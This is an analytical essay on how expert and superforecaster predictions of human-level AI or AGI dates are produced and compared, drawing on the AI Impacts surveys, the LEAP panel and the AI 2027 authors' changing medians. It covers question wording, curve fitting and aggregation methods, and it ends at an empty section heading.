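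Respondents may not have based their HLMI date on their views about particular tasks. They also expected HLMI before machines could do a surgeon's job, which makes little sense if "every task" includes surgery. If people answer the broad question from a general impression of how fast AI is advancing, a year of impressive chatbots could change that answer without changing their views on mathematics or robotics. The 13-year shift would then be a real change in the answers, but weaker evidence that researchers had learned something about the remaining obstacles.

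Researchers may also have changed their minds about work that the 32 tasks leave out. Many of the tasks concern games, translation and speech, and few resemble a long project in an office or laboratory, which HLMI requires machines to do as well. The large shift in forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher, which involves such projects, supports this explanation. In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks, including replicating a machine learning paper, patching a security flaw in widely used software and wiring a new house, but it has no earlier forecasts to compare them with.

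The anonymized answers are public, so an analyst could check whether people who gave early dates for HLMI also gave early dates for the tasks they saw. If so, the HLMI forecasts would look less like expressions of a general mood. That pattern would still not show whether the same individuals had changed both answers since 2022.

Although researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved earlier, their answers to some repeated questions about explosive technological progress changed very little. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic acceleration in global technology was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years.

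The researchers didn't report a sudden acceleration in their own areas either. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. But this question covers all their time in the area, so one remarkable year might not change many answers.

### The missing results from 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) asked for recent surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Late that year, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon".

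The published series therefore ends in October 2023. Anyone who quotes 2047 in late 2026 is reporting what researchers thought three years earlier, before several generations of AI systems came out. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the survey's estimate for HLMI.

The 2024 answers would show whether the sharp drop after ChatGPT continued, stopped or partly reversed. They could also provide the first comparison for the seven tasks added in 2023, which are closer to the work of programmers, electricians and AI researchers than most of the original tasks are.

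## How one survey yields several headline dates

The answers that AI Impacts collected in October 2023 support a 50% date for human-level AI of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the target, the question format and how an analyst combines the answers. The headline date could therefore change from any of these to any other even if no researcher changed their mind.

### Every task or every occupation

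The target makes the largest difference to the date. The 2047 date is for HLMI (every task) and the 2116 date is for FAOL (every occupation), although the two look like nearly the same event. The FAOL date was more than 60 years later in all three surveys, so an odd sample in one year can't explain the gap. In an early version of their paper, Grace and colleagues list four possible explanations.

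One difference between the questions is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about FAOL might have allowed for wars or other disasters. But they gave FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051, while the HLMI group gave HLMI more than 50%. To explain that gap, researchers would have to expect disruption to prevent or delay success in at least three in five cases where machines would otherwise have succeeded by then. That would be a very pessimistic view of the 28 years to 2051, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

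Respondents might also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not of a task, though two other results are evidence against this. People asked when machines could do an AI researcher's job, which involves little physical work, gave a later date than other people gave for HLMI. And when AI Impacts asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

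A third possibility is that people misread FAOL as requiring adoption by employers, which the published answers can't rule out.

The remaining explanation is that thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious. Before the FAOL question, respondents had considered four specific jobs and named one of the hardest they could think of. A consistent person couldn't date FAOL earlier than that job. Someone asked about "every task" has the same reason to think of the hardest one, but the form doesn't prompt them to. This explanation fits the results best, because the dates for surgeons and AI researchers were already later than the date for HLMI. AI Impacts could test it by giving some people the FAOL question without the questions about jobs, and others the same question with the instruction about disruption added.

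Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their own area since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, which is much closer to the HLMI date. However, AI could reach human level in most research areas and still be unable to do every task.

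### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts (2022) asked the HLMI question in two formats, which it used again in 2023. Half of respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and said how many years it would take for HLMI to have each chance of existing. The other half were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and said how likely HLMI was to exist by the end of each. Grace and colleagues call these formats "fixed-probabilities" and "fixed-years".

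Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

| Target | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The longest period differs because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which AI Impacts kept so that each survey would match the last.

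The median respondent asked for a number of years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 40. The gap is similar after Grace and colleagues turn the answers into curves and average them. The 50% date is then 17 years away (2040) for people asked for years and 34 years away (2057) for people asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

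Changing both the target and the question format widens the range further. Researchers asked for years typically gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2043, while those asked for probabilities typically gave them a 10% chance of being able to do every job by 2073.

The question format also affects forecasts for single jobs. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those asked for years instead, only about 15% put the 50% date at 2043 or later.

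Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate. Asking for the year of a 90% chance may encourage people to assume that HLMI will arrive eventually. Respondents who doubt that it will can write "never", but they have to think of it, whereas those asked for probabilities can enter low numbers. An analyst could compare the formats on the survey's near-term tasks by checking which gave more accurate dates for the tasks AI has since learned to do.

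### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the formats, an analyst has to estimate what each person would have said about other years. Comparing surveys also requires this, because "in 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the next one. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This gives a smooth curve that starts at the date of the survey and has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three.

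The analyst must therefore decide which misses matter most. Grace and colleagues chose the curve that minimized the squared error:

Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the person gave for a given year, and *qᵢ* is the probability on the fitted curve for the same year. This measure gives a miss near 100% the same weight as an equal-sized miss near 50%, even though the miss near 100% changes the odds far more. Adamczewski describes one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, for whom the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is about the same as when a curve gives 60% and the person said 50%. But moving from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, whereas the fitted curve multiplied this respondent's odds by 777.

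Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which penalizes that kind of miss heavily:

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *qᵢ*)]

He also tried "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. They avoid the problem altogether, but how they work is proprietary.

The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the squared error or tried other standard families of curves. By his informal estimate, the squared error had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He says he doesn't fully understand why the forecast changed so little, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. In the examples he shows, the worst miss was always at the 10% or 90% point, so a headline that reports the 50% date would be affected least.

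### Averaging the curves or taking the median

Once each person has a curve, the analyst has to combine the curves. Suppose three experts give the chance of full automation by 2050 as 5%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. The third expert's high estimate raises the mean, but the median would still be 20% if that estimate were 21%.

For a later year, the same three experts might say 30%, 90% and 99%. The doubtful expert pulls the mean down to 73%, while the median is 90%. A forecast based on medians therefore tends to start lower and finish higher than one based on means. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four jobs in the survey.

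The effect is strongest for FAOL. Even in the unprocessed answers, the mean chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25% and the median was 10%. In the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of researchers near 0% and another near 100%, so if the mean for such a year were about 50%, almost no individual researcher's forecast would be close to it.

Adamczewski prefers the median, but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Means don't have this property, and the mean year is useless here because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which made the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL about 784,000 years.

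Another common method is the geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used for its 2022 forecasts. It responds more to extreme views than the ordinary mean does. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, it falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents gave answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

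Adamczewski avoided this by capping the extreme answers, and found that the result depended heavily on the cap. The geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every probability above 90% to 90%. He considers this an extreme adjustment, since the survey asked people to name dates for 10% and 90%.

These choices affect the ends of the forecast much more than the middle. Adamczewski used flexible curves and medians and got 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the original ones. The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers therefore explains little of the 69-year gap between the two dates.

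### Pooling tasks and occupations

Adamczewski goes further and treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He puts the answers to both into a single pool and resamples the FAOL answers, which are fewer, so that each target has equal weight. He then takes the median of the flexible curves. His results compare with the original method as follows:

| Forecast | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
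|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves and means | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both targets, flexible curves and medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 median for FAOL is from Adamczewski's own run of the original method, and is six years earlier than the published date.

He recommends summarizing the pooled result as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and leaving out the 50% date. This gives readers some idea of the uncertainty, but the apparent precision at the far end comes mostly from using medians. Pooling alone would put the 80% date between 2110 and 2843, so the change from means to medians must have moved it earlier, to 2103. The same change probably explains why the pooled 20% date is so close to the FAOL date, since medians give little weight to a minority who expect automation soon.

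The summary also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. In the charts that Grace and colleagues published, the narrow band around the average curve shows only how precisely a large sample measures the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

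The case for pooling is that a reader who sees only one target gets a misleading answer. AI Impacts acknowledged this in 2022, warning that its HLMI figure was probably low as an overall estimate because it left out FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that only seven reported a result for either target, and six of those gave HLMI alone.

Pooling may produce a date that isn't a forecast of anything. If people understood FAOL as adoption by employers, 2073 mixes the date of an invention with the date of its spread through the economy. Adamczewski concedes that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on the wording. He replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two answer formats, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should also object to 2047. This is a fair point, but the two formats at least concern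 the same event. Adamczewski rates his confidence in pooling the targets as moderate.

### Whether the shift survives

A method can give the wrong date in every survey and still measure the change between surveys correctly, provided that it is wrong by the same amount each time. The 2022 data make it possible to check several of the choices. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives the HLMI forecast separately for each format, as the 2023 paper does:

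| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Fall in years | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50%, both formats | 37 years | 24 years | 13 | 35% |
| HLMI, 50%, people asked for years | 29 years | 17 years | 12 | 41% |
| HLMI, 50%, people asked for probabilities | 46 years | 34 years | 12 | 26% |
| HLMI, 10%, both formats | 7 years | 4 years | 3 | 43% |
| FAOL, 50%, both formats | 142 years | 93 years | 49 | 35% |
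| FAOL, 10%, both formats | 28 years | 14 years | 14 | 50% |

About one year of each drop is due to the time that passed between the surveys. The 2022 figures for the separate formats come from AI Impacts' first analysis, before small corrections moved the combined HLMI date from 2059 to 2060.

The shift appears in every row. Grace and colleagues note that even the longer HLMI wait from 2023, 34 years, is shorter than the combined wait from 2022, 37 years. The forecast would therefore have moved closer even if AI Impacts had dropped the format that gives earlier dates. Comparing the same format across years is better evidence, and the wait fell by 12 years in both formats.

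The size of the shift is less certain. In both surveys, people asked for probabilities gave dates 17 years later than people asked for years, so the effect of the format cancels out when the shift is measured in years, but not when it is measured as a share of the original wait. By contrast, the HLMI and FAOL shifts match as shares but differ by 36 years, so the choice of target affects only the shift in years. AI Impacts described the fall as "1-5 decades". No single unit removes both effects, so anyone comparing the surveys carefully has to name the target and the format.

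The choice of probability also matters. The 10% date for HLMI moved two years earlier and the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, but the 10% date was already so close that its shift removed a larger share of the remaining time.

The effect of choosing means or medians is harder to check, because Adamczewski reanalyzed only the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues' significance test is a partial check, because it used answers without fitted curves and left out the highest and lowest, so a few extreme views could not have produced the result. The test covered only people asked for years. The wait they predicted for HLMI fell by 12.5 years, almost the same as the 12 years from the averaged curves. Their predicted wait for FAOL fell by 37.5 years, compared with 49 for the averaged curves of both question formats, so the published FAOL shift could easily be a decade or more too large.

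Nobody appears to have published a pooled date for 2022. The HLMI and FAOL forecasts both moved earlier at their 10% and 50% points, so a pooled forecast would almost certainly have moved earlier too, though by an unknown amount. Adamczewski's public code, *espai* (posted by tadamcz), lets users change the answer format, the type of curve, the measure of error and the method of averaging. Anyone could use it to apply the same steps to the 2022 answers, which are also public.

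AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Adamczewski's changes as improvements, and he says the group plans to use his code for future surveys. If AI Impacts also adopts his pooled forecast, the figure to compare with the next survey's 50% date will be 2073. A reader who compares that date with 2047 could conclude that researchers had pushed AGI back by 26 years when their forecasts had not changed.

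## Repeated forecasts from a fixed panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same people about AI roughly once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Each round, or wave, has five or six questions. The Institute intends to repeat old questions from the second year onward.

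Murphy and colleagues looked for experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. Of the 339 who completed at least one of the first three waves, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts who answer every survey earn $2,000 a year, and the Institute awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

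Of the people who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the Institute invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for these differences, but the weighting hardly changes the results.

### What a matched panel removes

The more people disagree, the more a group's forecast can move when its membership changes, and LEAP's experts disagree a lot. In the first three waves, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Comparing each expert's new answer with their old one removes the effect of turnover.

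It also makes small changes easier to detect, because lasting differences between people cancel out. Suppose that *n* people answer in each round and that their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the change in the average is then:

- σ√(2/*n*) for two separate samples
- σ√(2(1 − *r*)/*n*) for a matched panel

Here *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If *r* is 0.75, the matched panel's error is half that of separate samples of the same size. Separate samples would need four times as many people to measure the change equally well.

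The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. A matched comparison leaves out everyone who quit, and their views may have changed differently from those of the experts who stayed. Taking part may also change members' views, because they have to think about AI every month and can compare their forecasts with the group's, which most experts outside the panel don't do.

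*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the paper on Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, reports that researchers who had answered in 2016 gave similar forecasts for human-level machine intelligence three years later. But the 2019 survey worded the question differently, which could have hidden a change in their views.

### The first repeated question

LEAP's first repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Institute asked it in mid-2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The question uses the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

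Panelists spread their probability across the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level, the average weighted by those probabilities. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8, for example, raises the expected level by 0.20. These are the averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
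|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Many individuals moved further than the averages did. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. Some of this movement must be noise, because few people would give the same probabilities nine months later even if their views had not changed.

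The average change looks too large to be noise. If individual changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9, because 26% of them exceed one point. The standard error of the average for 264 people would then be about 0.05. There are at most about 60 superforecasters, so the standard error of their average would be more than twice as large, but their average also rose more.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that LEAP may help distinguish real updating from noise and show which experts update most appropriately. With two rounds, researchers can distinguish updating from noise for a group but not for one person. A panelist whose answer went from 7 to 9 may have changed her mind or answered carelessly once, and only a third answer would help to tell which.

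Experts mostly moved toward level 8, in the middle of the upper range. Among those who answered twice, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Level 8 also replaced level 7, which had been the most common choice among superforecasters in 2025. Across all experts in each wave, the average probability given to level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%.

### What the change implies for AGI dates

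The same people expected more from AI by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, so turnover in the panel cannot explain the change. Many of them probably also came to expect AGI sooner. But the question doesn't mention AGI, and panelists could have raised their answers because companies were adopting existing AI faster than expected. A panelist could also have moved her date for AGI from 2065 to 2050 without changing what she expected by 2040.

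There is also no standard way to convert levels into years. Suppose a panelist thinks that AGI before 2040 would raise AI's impact by two levels. If nothing else changed, a rise of 0.20 levels in her forecast would mean she had added 10 percentage points to the chance of AGI by then. If she thought AGI would add only one level, the same rise would mean 20 points. Either would be a substantial revision for someone who started at 10%, so a small change on this scale could accompany a large change in forecast AGI dates.

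### LEAP's question about AGI

The Institute also asked about AGI directly in the 2026 survey, its eighth wave. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

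This is easier than HLMI in some ways, because HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but harder in another, because the system has to beat a professional who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues. A footnote in the Institute's post defines the system differently, as one that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's definition sets a higher standard of performance and leaves out the cost limit, so anyone repeating the question should use the longer wording.

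AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2045. Different people might also be voting by then, since the Forecasting Research Institute has committed to running LEAP for only three years. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport, as happened with a 23% figure in the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

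### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The Institute asked experts how likely this agreement is to come before 2100 and, if it does, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. The 2050 date therefore excludes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, although the heading in the Institute's post doesn't mention that condition.

To get an ordinary forecast, multiply the two probabilities:

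P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

The Institute also published the experts' 25% and 75% dates, which give these results:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.5 divided by 0.8 is 0.625. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, a straight line puts the date halfway between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057. The true date could be slightly earlier, since the experts gave later years progressively less probability. The 2047 date from AI Impacts isn't conditional on HLMI ever arriving, so LEAP's comparable date is 2057 rather than 2050.

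This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all. But the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date, and group medians need not combine in this way. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives by then | Overall 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2040 | 2040 |
| B | 80% | 2070 | 2077 |
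| C | 50% | 2050 | 2100 |

B spreads her conditional probability evenly from 2040 to 2100. The group's median answers are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's, so the method above could give 2057, but the median of the three overall dates is 2077. Other combinations make the method's estimate too late instead of too early.

The Institute could avoid the problem by calculating an overall date for each panelist, recording "never" for anyone who gives AGI less than a 50% chance, and then taking the median. Until it does, 2057 is a rough estimate.

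Any repeat of the question will need both the probability and the conditional date. If the median expert's probability rose from 80% to 90% and the conditional date stayed at 2050, the headline date would not change, but the overall date would move about four years earlier, to 2053.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

LEAP's superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2060 for "advanced AI". The two forecasts differ in almost every respect, so the 13-year gap is not a reliable measure of how much superforecasters' views changed in the three and a half years between them.

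The 2022 target was a list of tests. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these were close to the tests in Metaculus's stricter question, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. A system could pass either set without being able to replace office workers.

The 2060 date was also unconditional. If the superforecasters' 2026 answers had the same spread as the experts', their overall 50% date would be about 2054, which alone would remove more than half of the apparent 13-year shift.

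The procedures also differed. In 2022, forecasters worked in teams for several months and tried to persuade one another, and the superforecasters' disagreement about advanced AI shrank by 38%. LEAP's panelists answer alone. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters gave dates for advanced AI. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, supplied LEAP's superforecasters from its own list, so some people may have taken part in both projects, but nobody has published a matched comparison.

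A follow-up survey shows how much forecasts depend on the definition of AGI. Between November 2022 and February 2023, superforecasters from the tournament gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labor, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. ChatGPT came out during the survey, so AI news is unlikely to explain why this forecast was so much more cautious than the earlier one of 2060. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AI could pass the tests long before it could replace workers.

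But their views on AGI itself were unstable. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within the next 50 years, or by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain that difference. The follow-up had no team discussion or reward for accuracy, so some people may have answered quickly.

Another tournament question is closer to LEAP's, because it also depended on someone's judgment that AGI existed. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI had arrived. The 2026 figures below are the median chance before 2100 multiplied by one half:

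| Group | 2022, Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 2026, LEAP majority agrees AGI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 40% by 2047 |
| Experts | 45.5% | 40% by 2050 |

The superforecasters' figure roughly doubled, while the experts' figure fell slightly. The longer-range forecasts changed less. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave 85%. In LEAP, both groups gave 80%. If the shift is real, superforecasters came to expect AGI sooner without becoming much more confident that it would arrive this century.

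That reading assumes that Bostrom and a majority of LEAP's panelists have similar standards. The expert comparison is especially weak because only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, including specialists in nuclear and biological risks. Superforecasters may simply have moved toward the experts' view. Neither group is clearly the better guide, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

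The Institute could measure the change properly by repeating the 2022 questions with the superforecasters who belong to both groups. Team discussion in the first round would still affect their answers, but the people and the questions would be the same.

### Other waves of the panel

LEAP's other surveys show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In the fourth wave, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A panelist who noticed this had a reason to revise her other forecasts, but the published answers would not change until the Institute asked again.

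News can arrive during a wave. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who answered in the last three days could have seen a result that earlier respondents could not, so the timing of individual answers may matter when the Institute repeats the question.

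Readers also need to check the summaries against the full results. After the Institute published its fifth wave in February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the blog post about superforecasters' views of AI forecasting left out nuance in the full report. Readers who see only the heading with the 2050 date similarly miss nuance in the eighth wave's AGI result.

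The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered risks from AI and did not repeat the AGI question, but one of its results could still affect the forecast AGI date. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so a sufficiently capable system that governments kept off the market would not count. A panelist who came to expect such restrictions should therefore move her date later, even if her view of the technology had not changed.

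## AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

When one person's forecasts change, turnover among forecasters can't be the cause. Two *AI 2027* authors have published their own forecasts from as far back as 2018. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the scenario's lead author, released it with colleagues on April 3, 2025. Eli Lifland, who wrote Samotsvety's 2022 post, worked on its timelines. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives by the end of the year.

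In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a history of both authors' median dates for AGI, with a quotation or explanation for most entries. The group uses AGI to mean TED-AI, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives Kokotajlo's main entries, plus a final row from the update that AI Futures Project published in April 2026:

| Date of forecast | Median | What Kokotajlo was forecasting |
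|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Human-level AI, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | HLMI, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | "AI timelines", as he later recalled them |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | An "intelligence explosion" |
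| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI |

Lifland's medians were later but followed a similar path. They went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. By January 2026 he had moved his median later, to January 2035, before shifting it earlier to about mid-2033 in April 2026.

### Entries that measure something else

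The first two medians in Kokotajlo's history were converted from probabilities he gave for 2040. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by then, which AI Futures Project took to mean "something like" a median of 2070. But a 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with many medians. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, provided it had not already arrived, the median would be about 2061, and the 40% chance he gave in early 2020 would imply about 2047. The shift between the two entries would then be 14 years instead of 20. His original answers show only that he raised the chance for 2040 by ten percentage points.

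The next entry gives a date another 20 years earlier, but for a different event. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, would come by 2030. That point could come before or after AGI. His 2029 median for August 2021 suggests that his AGI date had fallen to around 2030, but not exactly when. That figure is itself a recollection, since AI Futures Project quotes the same remark for both August 2021 and December 2022. The history is also inconsistent about whether he joined OpenAI early or late in 2022. The slip is small, but it makes his move from 2029 to 2027 harder to date, because the group links that move with the new job.

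The entry about remote jobs is less of a problem. Kokotajlo also gave 2027 for AGI before and after it, so leaving it out would not change the trend.

Lifland's history also combines forecasts of different things. His first two medians are for transformative AI, and he took the 2060 figure from another forecaster whose views he described as roughly similar to his own. For April 2025, he added a year to his median for a "superhuman coder", which was 2030. AI Futures Project left out his 2020 Metaculus forecast of 2041 for weakly general AI. Including it would have made him appear to push his AGI forecast back by 19 years in 2021.

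These joins matter because they coincide with most of the shortening in Kokotajlo's timelines. His median fell by 43 years between 2018 and December 2022, when the entries mix inferred dates, different milestones and recollections. It moved later over the next three years, when most entries are direct statements about AGI. Lifland's history is better evidence of a change of mind in recent years. His median fell from 2038 to 2031 between January 2024 and April 2025, long after he had stopped using transformative AI as his target.

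### Mode, median and a single run of a model

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI was 2027, although his median was already 2028. The mode and median can also move separately. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving that year, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, leaving 47% for later or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029 because her cumulative probability is 43% by the end of 2028 and 53% by the end of 2029.

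Although 2027 is her most likely year for AGI, she gives it only a 20% chance. If she shifted five percentage points from 2028 to 2030, her median would move into 2030 but her mode would still be 2027. If she instead shifted six points from 2027 to 2028, her mode would move to 2028 and her median would not change.

*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog, said that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer, while the group was writing its scenario. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it "would be annoying". In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, Lifland similarly said that moving the scenario's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The launch post suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one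 faster than about four in five possible futures.

A detailed story also differs from a forecast of the most likely year. Lifland pointed out that if a very surprising event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include one, but the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. Some surprises would be setbacks, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, so a story that omits them all could put AGI too early.

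AI Futures Project's third statistic is the date its forecasting model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version that predicts when an automated coder will arrive. It assumes that AI currently makes coding *u* times as fast, that an automated coder would make it *U* times as fast, and that the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months. The wait in months is then:

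*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But his actual median for an automated coder was November 2027, because he relied on a fuller model and adjusted its result.

Even with the full model, a single run with every parameter at its median may not give the median date. Suppose AGI requires solving two unrelated problems, each with a median date of 2030. A run with both at their medians gives AGI in 2030, but the chance that researchers solve both by then is only one in four, so the median date for AGI is later. To find it, a forecaster has to run the model many times with different combinations of parameter values and take the middle result.

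### The delay that newspapers reported

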